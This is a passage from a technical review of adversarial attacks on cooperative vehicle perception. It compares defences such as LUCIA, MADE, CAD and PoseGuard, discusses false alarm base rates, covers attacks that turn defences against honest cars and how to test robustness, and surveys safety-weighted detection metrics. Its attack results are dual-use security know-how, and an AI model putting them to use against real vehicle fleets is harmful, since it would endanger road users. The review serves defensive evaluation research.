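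Because LUCIA does not label any agent as the attacker, *From Threat to Trust* measures the outcome of the attack. Its defence success rate is the share of frames in which the ego still detects the object that the attacker tried to remove. The paper gives the condition for a detection as an IoU of at least 0, which any box would meet, so the intended condition is presumably an IoU above 0. The rate is 94.93% in the abstract and 94.69% in the introduction, a difference too small to matter.

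A defence success rate depends on the attack as well as the defence, because an attack that fails on its own still counts as a success for the defence. The attack and defence success rates also need not add up to 100%, because both can fail on the same frame. In this paper, a removal attack succeeds only if the target disappears and the frame contains no more than two false boxes. If the target disappears but the frame contains ten false boxes, the attack and the defence have both failed.

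For attacks that try to remove every object, the paper uses an object removal rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of detected boxes to true objects. This counts ghosts as recovered objects, so an ego that misses ten of twenty cars and reports ten ghosts has a removal rate of zero.

### Why small shifts escape

These defences were built to find large errors. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang and colleagues tested all four, along with MATE, against false data that moves a car only slightly. They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from honest traffic, so 5% of honest cases raised an alarm. To get a detection rate for LUCIA, they applied a threshold to its feature distances. They also tested their own defence, PoseGuard. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, with ranges where they tried several versions of the attack.

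| Fusion method and data | Size of shift | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 0.5–2 m | 50.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 96.0 |
| AttFusion, OPV2V | up to 0.5 m | 11.0–13.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 80.0–83.8 |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 0.5–2 m | 46.7 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.3 |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | up to 0.5 m | 6.1–8.1 | 8.2–8.5 | 7.0–7.3 | 57.6–58.6 |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 0.5–2 m | 72.7 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 98.0 |
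| CoBEVT, OPV2V | up to 0.5 m | 5.0–6.2 | 4.8 | 7.0–7.5 | 76.0–77.0 |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 0.5–2 m | 21.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | up to 0.5 m | 5.5–6.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 48.9–53.3 |

When shifts stayed within half a metre, no existing defence caught more than about 13%, and most results were very close to the 5% that random alarms would catch. ROBOSAC and MATE, tested only on the larger shifts, caught at most 5%.

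LUCIA and MADE miss these attacks because they average over the whole feature map. The map in these tests has 704 × 200 cells, about 140,000, and the false data clearly changes only about 50 of them. Suppose two honest maps differ by 1 unit per cell on average, and the attack adds 9 units in each of 50 cells. The total difference grows by 450 units, or 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between frames. In a patch of 400 cells around the car, the same 450 units more than double the difference. In the experiment, LUCIA's average trust score for the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

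CAD checks local areas, but the shifted box still covers most of the ground under the real car. Shifting a 4-metre-long box half a metre sideways puts 2 square metres of it on free ground. That is between the two values the paper gives for CAD's minimum conflict area, about 2.7 square metres in one place and 1.7 in another. CAD's result for such shifts could therefore depend heavily on which value is used.

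PoseGuard works in three stages:

1. It selects objects close enough to the ego's planned path to affect its driving.
2. It compares the merged detection of each object with what the ego detects alone, and clears the object if the two agree.
3. For the remaining objects, it compares the agents' features inside the box and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

The rates in the table come from the third stage alone. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacked object had already been selected, so the full system could catch fewer attacks. For example, a car shifted half a metre sideways still has an IoU of 0.6 with its true position, so a lenient second stage would not select it.

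PoseGuard also depends on the attack strengthening the false features so that they outweigh the honest ones. When the false features had normal strength, the attack worked less often, but PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15% of attempts. The lowest rates in the table come from just 45 V2X-Real scenarios, so a measured 49% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 64%.

### How many alarms are real

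A 5% false positive rate is common in statistics, but a vehicle repeats the test many times. With one check per frame at ten frames a second, honest traffic produces a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. If PoseGuard checks three objects in each frame and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a given frame rises from 5% to 14%.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are:

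share real = (attack rate × TPR) ÷ (attack rate × TPR + honest rate × FPR)

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is attacked, and the defence has a true positive rate (TPR) of 84%, the best measured for small shifts, and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. In a million frames, it catches 84 of the 100 attacked frames and wrongly flags 49,995 of the 999,900 unattacked frames. Only 84 of its 50,079 alarms are real, or about 0.2%.

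Even if the defence caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would still be 0.2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm every 20 minutes. None of these studies reports how many attacks its defence would catch at that rate.

Requiring alarms in several consecutive frames reduces false alarms. If errors were independent between frames, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.0125%, and the defence would still catch 59% of attacks that last three frames. But errors not caused by an attack tend to persist. A parked truck that one car's sensor detects poorly will probably look just as suspicious in the next frame.

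The harm from false alarms also depends on how the ego responds to them. Ignoring one collaborator for a tenth of a second does little harm, but if the ego permanently excluded a collaborator after a single alarm, a false alarm rate of 5% per frame would remove the average honest car after only 20 frames, or two seconds.

### When the defence excludes honest agents

Liu and colleagues designed physical objects that make a chosen honest car contradict its neighbours. An attacker can place one of these objects to exploit false alarms. No vehicle is compromised and every message is true, so any alarm about a collaborator is a false positive.

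The table gives their results on OPV2V for a car with a reshaped rear, which the chosen vehicle often fails to detect from behind. For MATE, the study counts ten-frame sequences that end with trust in the honest car below a threshold. For MADE, it counts frames in which the ego marks the honest car as malicious, and for LUCIA, frames in which trust in the honest car falls below 0.1.

| Defence | Honest car penalised, normal scene | Honest car penalised, with the object | AP@0.5, normal scene | AP@0.5, with the object |
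|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, late fusion | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| MADE, AttFusion | 9.9% | 52.1% | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| LUCIA, AttFusion | 31.7% | 32.9% | 80.8 | 74.8 |

The object raised wrongful penalties by 75 percentage points under MATE and by only one under LUCIA, but AP fell further under LUCIA. Part of each fall probably comes from the object itself, which the ego may miss whatever the defence does. MATE also uses trust as a continuous weight, so a car that drops below the threshold still contributes to the result. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the honest car's detection of the object, MATE penalised the car in 98.3% of sequences, yet AP was 84.5, higher than in the attack with fewer penalties.

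The normal-scene column matters even if nobody builds such an object. LUCIA almost ignored an honest car in nearly a third of frames with no attack. AttFusion scored 88.6 in a separate test without a defence, so LUCIA may have lowered the score by nearly eight points when there was no attack. But Liu and colleagues ran LUCIA without the averaging of neighbouring cells that its designers used, and they found that more averaging reduces wrongful penalties.

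One experiment removed an honest car from every frame to find the largest drop in average precision (AP) that wrongful exclusion can cause. AP fell by 4.8 points with the weakest detector and by 10.6 with AttFusion. The drop depends on how much only the removed car could see, and an attacker can choose a car that sees much that the others can't.

For CAD, the study counts a success when CAD reports a conflict at the object's position, which happened in up to 50.8% of frames. This result is weaker than the others because a conflict on the map alone does not identify the honest car as the culprit.

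Liu and colleagues argue that a defence that reacts more strongly to a disagreement about one object is better at catching targeted attacks but easier to turn against an honest car. ROBOSAC compares whole sets of boxes, so it hardly reacted to the objects Liu and colleagues used, but it also misses small shifts. PoseGuard concentrates on single objects, so it may be more exposed, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only against false data, not against objects of this kind.

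TrustReflect is a partial remedy. Each car first runs the defence on its own data and marks doubtful areas, which the other cars leave out when they calculate trust. This cut the rate of wrongful penalties from 87.8% to 28.6% under MATE, and from 31.7% to 9.4% under LUCIA in normal scenes. But a malicious car could withhold what it sees in an area without losing trust by marking that area as doubtful.

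Some defences have detection rates but no AP. PoseGuard flags a suspicious object, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify what the ego should do next. That choice could matter more than the detection rate. If the ego discards the object, a half-metre error becomes a missing car. If it uses its own detection instead, it loses little when it sees the car well, but it may have no detection when the car is hidden.

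## When does a good score under attack show robustness and not a weak attack?

Every score under attack comes from an attack that somebody chose to run. If a detector keeps an AP of 0.8 under one attack, a better attack may still bring it down to 0.2. What a buyer or a regulator would want to know is the worst-case AP:

worst-case AP = lowest AP over all allowed attacks ≤ AP under any attack tested

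An allowed attack stays within stated limits, such as how far a message may change and how many collaborators are malicious. A test can't try every message within those limits, so it gives only an upper bound on the worst-case AP. This bound is too high to be useful if the attack is weak, and a stronger attack lowers it.

Even the lowest score from a set of attacks can overstate robustness. Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing appears in 100 frames. One attack hides the pedestrian in the first 50 and another in the last 50, so recall is 50% under each. An attacker who picks the better attack for each frame reduces recall to zero.

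### Misleading gradients

Researchers learned from work on image classifiers to distrust good scores. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing defences well.

A misleading gradient is a common cause of good scores that don't reflect robustness. Most attacks search for a harmful input by following the gradient, a list of how strongly each input number affects the result and in which direction. A defence can spoil the gradient without removing the harmful inputs, so the search fails and the system looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, none of them backed by a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on this effect.

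The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways that gradients can become unreliable. They can be missing or wrong because a step in the calculation is not differentiable, random because the defence adds randomness, or explode or vanish because the defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output. Cooperative detectors can have similar properties without being designed as defences. CodeFilling rounds features to codebook entries, which often cancels a small change completely, and GenComm uses random noise when it rebuilds features.

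The standard remedy for a weak attack is an adaptive one, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, but a study can include one and still overstate robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concluded that such testing cannot be automated. A checklist of warning signs isn't enough either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that the five commonly used signs of gradient obfuscation miss some cases.

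### Five detectors under the same conditions

Wang and colleagues ran several attacks on each of five cooperative detectors and kept everything else the same, including the limit on changes and the goal of removing objects. Differences in AP between attacks on the same detector therefore come from how well each attack uses the changes it is allowed.

Three of the attacks matter most here. The inherited attack uses the settings of earlier studies, which tested agents with identical sensors and networks. The per-frame search is a much more thorough version of that attack, with full access to the ego's detector. The trained generator, HetPoison, learned on a copy of that detector. The table gives AP@0.5 on OPV2V-H at the lower of the two limits.

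| Detector | No attack | Random noise | Inherited attack | Per-frame search | Trained generator | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.369 | 0.768 | 0.369 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.299 | 0.062 | 0.128 | 0.062 |

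A study that used only the inherited attack would have reported that HEAL loses about four points of AP. The generator takes away 67. On GenComm the order of the two stronger attacks reverses, and the generator leaves AP more than twice as high as the search does. Which detector counts as the most robust therefore depends on the attack:

| Rank | Inherited attack | Per-frame search | Trained generator | Lowest score |
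|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CodeFilling | CodeFilling | GenComm | CodeFilling |
| 2 | HEAL | GenComm | CodeFilling | GenComm |
| 3 | GenComm | HEAL | HEAL | HEAL |
| 4 | STAMP | STAMP | UniTrans | STAMP |
| 5 | UniTrans | UniTrans | STAMP | UniTrans |

GenComm looks best under the generator, but its lowest score is only about half of CodeFilling's. The last two places are practically a tie.

The lowest scores are still upper bounds, and other experiments by Wang and colleagues lowered four of the five further. A generator trained on UniTrans cut HEAL's score to 0.155. A search that started from the generator's output cut CodeFilling to 0.688, GenComm to 0.347 and UniTrans to 0.038. The ranking did not change, which is some evidence that the order is right, but the values may still be too high.

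### Signs of a weak attack

Extra options can never raise the worst-case AP, because the attacker is free to ignore them. If a measured score rises when the attacker gets more freedom, the attack has missed something. Published results contain several examples:

- **More effect from noise than from design.** On HEAL the inherited attack did less harm than random noise of the same size, 0.822 against 0.744.
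- **More computing, less harm.** A search with one step cut HEAL to 0.374, but one with two steps only to 0.604.
- **A larger limit, less harm.** As the limit on changes grew from 1.5 to 2 on the scale that Wang and colleagues use, CodeFilling's AP under the per-frame search rose from 0.784 to 0.814. At a limit of 5 it was still 0.812.
- **More attackers, less harm.** He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested ROBOSAC against the Pretend Benign attack and measured an AP@0.5 of 0.49 with one attacker and 0.75 with two. The second attacker could have sent honest data, so two attackers should do at least as much harm as one, provided the frames and the settings of the defence are the same.

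Another sign of a weak attack is that an attack with less access to the model does better than one with more. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) says that attacks succeeding without access to the network while attacks with full access fail is a strong indication of misleading gradients. HEAL shows a milder version of this pattern. A generator trained on CodeFilling, without using HEAL, lowered HEAL's AP to 0.159, while the search with full access lowered it only to 0.277.

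Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the structure of the detectors. On HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, the gradient is zero for more than 99% of the numbers in the malicious message, so a search that follows the gradient has no information about how to change them. On GenComm and UniTrans, where the gradient is nonzero across the whole message, the search beat the generator.

They also tried the usual adaptive remedies. Averaging over GenComm's randomness gave an AP of 0.382, practically the same as the ordinary search. On CodeFilling, methods meant for non-differentiable or random steps gave between 0.821 and 0.859, so all were weaker attacks than the ordinary search, which gave 0.800. A researcher could reasonably have stopped there and reported a robust AP of 0.80, but the generator lowered AP by another nine points.

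### Is CodeFilling really robust?

Repeatedly failing to break a system is weak evidence of robustness by itself. The evidence is stronger if there is a reason why no attack should do much better. Wang and colleagues looked for such a reason by removing the limit on changes and letting a hypothetical attacker send any codebook entries. AP fell only to 0.686, a drop of 0.190. The generator had already lowered AP to 0.707 in the same comparison, a drop of 0.169, or 89% of what the hypothetical attacker achieved.

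CodeFilling's protection seems to come from its rounding step. When the researchers added false data after this step, which a real attacker cannot do, AP fell to about 0.4.

This is good evidence but not proof. Codebook entries can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, so the 0.686 figure presumably also comes from a search. All these attacks aim to remove objects, but false objects also lower AP. On V2X-Real, with a camera on the malicious agent and the higher limit, random noise lowered CodeFilling's AP to 0.680, more than the generator did (0.706).

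### A defence needs its own attack

The strongest attack on an undefended detector may be useless against a defended one. Lin and colleagues tested five attacks on OPV2V, where the detector scored 0.91 without an attack. PGD and C&W are standard gradient searches, and AdvGPS falsifies the position an agent reports. The table gives AP@0.5.

| Attack | No defence | ROBOSAC | FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
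| PGD | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| C&W | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Tu and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AdvGPS | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Pretend Benign | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Lowest | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Against C&W, ROBOSAC undoes (0.88 − 0.29) ÷ (0.91 − 0.29), or 95%, of the damage. But an attacker facing ROBOSAC would switch to Pretend Benign, which was designed to pass checks like ROBOSAC's. The lowest score is 0.29 without the defence and 0.53 with it, so by this measure ROBOSAC undoes only (0.53 − 0.29) ÷ (0.91 − 0.29), or 39%, of the damage. The defence still helps because it forces the attacker to use a less destructive method, but it helps far less than the 95% measured against C&W alone.

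Two attacks that do similar damage to an undefended system can also differ widely in how well they work against a defence. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their generator with a constraint to keep its messages similar to honest ones, and another without it. Both reduced AP on STAMP to about 0.06 when there was no defence. With LUCIA in place, the constrained version removed 32.5% of the objects the ego had been detecting, and the unconstrained version removed 2.0%. Testing LUCIA against only the unconstrained version would have made it seem almost fully robust.

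A defence may itself give attackers the knowledge they need to adapt. In a group that uses CAD, a malicious vehicle receives the other vehicles' maps, and Tao and colleagues used these maps to choose where to place their ghosts. Against defences that don't share such maps, their attack did about as well as an older one, mostly because those defences already caught few targeted attacks.

New defences deserve the same caution. Lin and colleagues' STTrust adds checks over time and brought AP@0.5 back to 0.88 against Pretend Benign and two variants. All three attacks were designed to get past checks on single frames, so this is not yet an adaptive test. GLST, from He and colleagues, raised AP@0.5 under Pretend Benign from 0.37 to 0.82 in their own experiment. When Lin and colleagues ran it on a detector with a different fusion method, it raised AP only from 0.53 to 0.59, and on another detector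 it made no difference. It did better on the real recordings of V2V4Real, where AP rose from 0.32 to 0.50.

### What a comparable result must state

Two scores under attack are comparable only if both studies report the size of the change, the number of attackers, what the attackers know, how long the attack takes, whether it works on unknown models, and the variation between random seeds.

The same limit on the size of an attack's change can mean different things in different detectors, because the typical size of feature values differs between networks. Tao and colleagues limited the change in their standard searches to 1.0, Lin and colleagues to 0.5, and He and colleagues to 0.3, but a change of 0.5 may be large in one detector and small in another. Scaling the limit to the ego's own features, as in the comparison of five detectors, reduces this problem. The limit also affects which attack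 is strongest. When it was raised by 50%, the per-frame search became stronger than the generator on HEAL (AP of 0.088 against 0.130), and GenComm's AP under the search fell from 0.369 to 0.076.

A defence that works against one attacker can fail against several. Against one Pretend Benign attacker, LUCIA kept AP@0.5 at 0.85 and beat GLST. With two uncoordinated attackers its score was 0.25, and with four it was 0.11, while GLST scored 0.79 and 0.67. He and colleagues explain that malicious messages resemble one another, so a defence based on agreement treats several attackers as a consensus.

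The generator's score of 0.768 on GenComm is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The per-frame search varied by only 0.003. An attacker can train several generators and keep the strongest, so the lowest score among the runs is a better guide to the worst case than the average.

### White-box tests as threat and as bound

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the whole detector. The usual justification is that a compromised car already carries the shared network. Tao and colleagues add that manufacturers typically train one model centrally for all cars.

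This argument is weaker for fleets with cars from several makers, and it doesn't cover everything that a white-box test may assume. The per-frame search also uses the true position of every object in the current frame, which no attacker on a road would have. When Lin and colleagues removed access to the other agents' messages from a fast version of their attack, leaving only the attacker's own observations and the agents' relative positions, AP@0.5 under FLD rose from 0.61 to 0.82, and the share of attacks that got past the defence fell from 98% to 37%.

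The unrealistic test is still useful as a bound. An attacker who knows everything can send any message that an ignorant attacker could, so the worst case with full knowledge is at least as bad as the worst case without it. A system that survived an optimal white-box attack would be safe from all weaker attackers under the same limits. But real searches for attacks are not optimal, as HEAL demonstrated.

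Lin and colleagues measured white-box and transferred attacks on six detectors, each pairing one of two networks for processing LiDAR points (PointPillars or SECOND) with one of three fusion methods. The white-box attack used the target detector itself, while the transferred attacks used only the other five detectors and never queried the target. All scores are AP@0.5 on OPV2V without a defence.

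| Detector | No attack | White-box | Transferred | Transferred, fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars + V2VNet | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| PointPillars + AttFusion | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| PointPillars + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| SECOND + V2VNet | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| SECOND + AttFusion | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| SECOND + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

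SECOND with AttFusion scores highest under both transferred attacks but lowest under the white-box attack. A manufacturer that relied on the transferred results would pick the detector that would score lowest if attackers obtained its model.

An "unknown" detector can also resemble the detectors used to build the attack to varying degrees. Each detector in the table shares its LiDAR network with two of the other five and its fusion method with one. Under ROBOSAC, the average loss of AP@0.5 was 0.32 when the attack was built from all five other detectors, and 0.21 when it was built from only the three that used a different LiDAR network from the target.

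Transfer varies just as much among the detectors in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Generators trained on HEAL and STAMP worked almost as well against the other detector as against their own. No generator trained on another detector brought CodeFilling's AP below 0.847. On real recordings, the generator trained on CodeFilling left HEAL's AP at 0.658, although the corresponding generator did great damage to HEAL in simulation. A GenComm generator trained in simulation left AP at 0.744 on V2X-Real, while one trained on that dataset reduced it to 0.153. Successful transfer between one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that an attack will transfer between another pair.

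### Can the attack finish in time?

An attacker sending ten messages a second has about 100 milliseconds to prepare each one. The trained generator takes 2 milliseconds, after 6 to 16 minutes of training. On the same computer, which is designed for use in vehicles, the per-frame search took 2.3 seconds on HEAL, 13 seconds on GenComm and 29 seconds on UniTrans.

If only attacks that meet the deadline count, the search is excluded and GenComm again ranks first, with 0.768. This ranking is valid for the narrower question of what a known attack could do in traffic today. It is also fragile, because a variant of the generator that received slightly less information lowered GenComm's score to 0.698, about level with CodeFilling.

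A defence that is safe only because the best attack is too slow may not stay safe for long, since slow attacks tend to be made faster. Lin and colleagues' transferred attack took 5.7 seconds per message against PointPillars with V2VNet. The fast version took 54 milliseconds and did slightly more damage at an overlap of 0.5. Tao and colleagues gain time by choosing the target position two frames ahead, and their attack runs at 16 to 30 frames per second.

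The deadline is also not a sharp cutoff, since being slightly late weakens some attacks but barely affects others. Wang and colleagues found that a one-frame delay reduced the generator's damage to AP by at most 0.008 on HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, while it reduced the damage from a 50-step search by between 0.03 and 0.11.

Whether an attack is fast enough can depend on which steps are timed. A one-step search on UniTrans takes 81 milliseconds, which seems to meet the deadline. Wang and colleagues add the 42 milliseconds that fusion and detection take afterwards and count the attack as too slow, at 123 milliseconds. But the ego does the fusion and detection, so that time counts against the attacker only if the deadline is for finishing the frame rather than for sending the message. At the higher limit, this search cut AP to 0.038, below the generator's 0.078, so the choice of deadline changes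 which attack sets the bound.

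## How can a detection metric give dangerous errors more weight?

Average precision (AP) ignores at least five things that affect how dangerous an error is:

| What AP ignores | Two errors that can lower AP equally |
|---|---|
| Distance | Missing a car 8 metres ahead, or one 80 metres ahead |
| Direction of the error | Placing a truck too near, or too far away |
| Speed | Missing a parked car, or one approaching at 50 km/h |
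| Path conflict | Missing a car about to cross the ego's path, or one driving away from it |
| Object type | Missing a cyclist, or a van, if the two classes are equally common |

Hoss adds that a wrong speed estimate can make a correct detection unsafe, and that missing an object can be safe if the object is far enough away.

Some alternatives to AP score each box from the ego vehicle's position. Others give more weight to objects the ego might hit, or compare the driving plans produced from the detections.

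### Boxes that are too near or too far

If the ego places a truck too far ahead, it may brake too late. If it places the truck too near, it brakes early. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, therefore require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the ego. Their score, named after "uncompromising spatial constraints", has two factors:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT = (image area that both boxes share) ÷ (image area of the true box)

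ADR = ∛(q_closest × q_left × q_right), with q = min(1, distance to the true point ÷ distance to the predicted point)

IoGT (intersection over ground truth) measures how much of the object the predicted box covers in an image taken from the ego's position. A large enough box can cover the object in this image even if it is too far away, so ADR (average distance ratio) accounts for depth. It compares the predicted and ground-truth boxes by the distances to their closest points and to their outermost visible corners on the left and right. Both factors are capped at 1, so a predicted box that covers the object completely is not penalised for being too large or too near.

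USC cannot rank two boxes that both score 1. EC-IoU, or ego-centric intersection over union, which Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, introduced, is more gradual. It gives each point of the true object a weight that grows towards the ego:

w(point) = (distance to the object's centre ÷ distance to the point)^α

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) ÷ (W(G) + A(P) − A(P ∩ G))

P is the predicted box, G is the true box, and P ∩ G is their overlap. A is the ordinary area seen from above, and W is the area weighted by w. When the exponent α is 0, EC-IoU equals ordinary IoU. Like IoU, EC-IoU ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the predicted box matches the true box exactly.

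In the lengthwise direction alone, an object 4 metres long and centred 10 metres ahead extends from 8 to 12 metres. With an exponent of 2, the weighted length between distances a and b is 100 × (1/a − 1/b), so the whole object has a weighted length of 4.17.

- **One metre too near:** the box runs from 7 to 11 metres and shares the stretch from 8 to 11, which has a weighted length of 3.41. One metre of the box lies outside the object, so EC-IoU is 3.41 ÷ (4.17 + 1), or 0.66.
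- **One metre too far:** the box runs from 9 to 13 metres and shares the stretch from 9 to 12, which has a weighted length of 2.78. EC-IoU is 2.78 ÷ 5.17, or 0.54.

Ordinary IoU is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, in both cases. At a threshold of 0.7, ordinary IoU allows errors of up to 0.71 metres in either direction. EC-IoU allows up to 0.86 metres if the box is too near, but only up to 0.58 metres if it is too far.

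This difference shrinks with distance. For the same object centred 50 metres away, the two scores are 0.61 and 0.59. Liao and colleagues set the weight at every object's centre to 1 because they wanted to rank predictions for one object, not objects against each other. So if a benchmark replaces IoU with EC-IoU, a missed car 50 metres away still counts as much as one 5 metres away.

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, measure errors in metres. They draw one line through the ego vehicle along its direction of travel and another at right angles to it. The shortest distance from an object's surface to the first line is its lateral support distance, which a planner uses to steer. The shortest distance to the second is its longitudinal support distance, which the planner uses to choose a speed. The support distance error is the larger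 of the absolute errors in these two distances.

The next table applies all four measures to a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, centred 10 metres ahead, either in the ego's lane or 3.5 metres to the side. The exponent in EC-IoU is 2, and the viewpoint for USC is at a height between the car's floor and roof.

| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU | USC | Support distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
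| Car ahead, 1 m too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.0 m |
| Car ahead, 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.0 m |
| Car in next lane, 0.5 m towards the ego's lane | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.5 m |
| Car in next lane, 0.5 m away from the ego's lane | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.5 m |

The third row resembles a pose-shift attack that makes a neighbouring car appear to drift into the ego's lane. EC-IoU hardly distinguishes this shift from one the other way, and USC gives both fairly good scores. The support distance error distinguishes them only if researchers keep its sign, which is positive when the predicted box sticks out towards the ego's path.

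Deng and colleagues also tested how well IoU reflects collision risk. From recorded drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, they collected every case in which an object's true shape or its detected box overlapped an enlarged outline of the ego, which they treated as a collision. Mean IoU was nearly the same whether both the shape and the box overlapped the outline (0.903) or only one did (0.904). Mean support distance error was higher when only one did, at 0.162 metres compared with 0.114.

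The measure can also account for future positions by moving the predicted shape along the object's true path and comparing it with the ego's position some seconds later. A box error on a car that is still far from the ego's path can then count if the paths later converge.

### Objects the ego could hit

*Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) sorts the true objects into three ranks and calculates recall for each. An object is an imminent risk if it and the ego vehicle will collide at their present speeds and headings before the ego vehicle can stop. It is a potential risk if the two could collide within that time with each accelerating in any direction at up to 7.5 m/s². All other objects form the third rank.

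In 24 sequences from the Waymo dataset, 952 of 27,973 labelled objects were potential risks and none were imminent risks. If an attack removed exactly those 952 from a perfect set of detections, ordinary recall would fall by 3.4 percentage points, but recall for potential risks would fall from 100% to zero. The sequences lack imminent risks because ordinary recordings rarely contain near-crashes, and Bansal and colleagues recommend filling this gap with synthetic data.

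Recall by rank covers distance, speed and path conflict, but it treats a pedestrian and a lorry alike. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) also accounts for how severe a collision would be. Its score starts from the quality of detection and tracking and includes a penalty for late detections. In each frame, the method predicts which missed objects would come closer than a safe distance, and multiplies the score by a factor for the worst of them. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 if a death is likely.

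In one example, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false detections, giving 100% precision and 56% recall. Its safety score is 0 because it misses a cyclist in the ego vehicle's path. The recorded scene contained no such conflict, so the researchers raised the speeds to create one. The safety score can also be high when average precision (AP) is low. In a simulated rural scene with only two objects to detect, the detector RRC had a mean AP of 0.14 and a safety score of 0.79, because the object that was hard to detect was too far away to matter.

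The metric is poorly suited to comparing attacks frame by frame, because an attack that hides only the cyclist scores zero, the same as one that hides everything.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use continuous values instead. Each object's weight is its criticality times its severity. Criticality depends on how soon the object and the ego will collide or pass close to each other:

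criticality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 × (time to collision − 2.5 s)))

This gives 0.99 for a collision one second away and 0.01 for one four seconds away. A nearby pedestrian always gets 1, because pedestrians can change direction suddenly. Severity comes from statistical models fitted to real accidents. The sum of the weights counts the most dangerous error 16 times, the next one 4 times and each of the others once.

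EPSM was tested on 4,995 simulated frames with artificial sensor errors, taken from 159 scenarios that end in a crash. In one scenario, the ego vehicle fails to detect a car coming from the left. As the car approaches, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Over all the frames, mean recall was 0.95 and the mean object safety score was 0.70.

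### Comparing plans instead of boxes

A planner-centric metric runs the vehicle's planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the two plans differ. A missed car that would not have changed the plan then counts for nothing. One version, planning KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the planner assigns to future positions. A simpler version, the average displacement error, is the mean distance between the planned positions:

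average displacement error = mean over time of |position planned with detections − position planned with true objects|

The final displacement error uses only the last planned position.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h when an attack hides the pedestrian at the crossing. The planner would brake at 7.5 m/s² if it were given the true objects, but it keeps its speed when given the detected ones. After 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, the two plans' positions are 0.9, 3.8, 8.4 and 14.9 metres apart, so the average displacement error is 7.0 metres and the final displacement error is 14.9 metres.

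A ghost pedestrian would produce the same numbers, because the plans with and without the attack would be swapped. Displacement measures how much an attack changes the plan, but it does not distinguish a collision from an unnecessary stop.

Such scores depend on the planner and, as Deng and colleagues point out, on how it was trained. Bansal and colleagues add that a planner pursues goals other than safety. A missed object that delays the journey could change the plan as much as one that threatens a crash.

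### How well the scores predict driving

The best evidence for a weighted metric would be that it predicts collisions better than AP does. Two studies tested this by running several detectors on the same simulated vehicle and correlating each detector's scores with the driving results.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report correlations with the collision rate for USC and for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of NDS is mean AP, and the other half measures errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of the matched boxes. Their combined score is:

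NDS-USC = (NDS + mean USC of matched boxes) ÷ 2

The correlations come from the experiment in *USC*, which covered only 12 camera-based models (two baselines and ten fine-tuned versions). Each model ran in 100 simulations of one valet-parking task with emergency braking.

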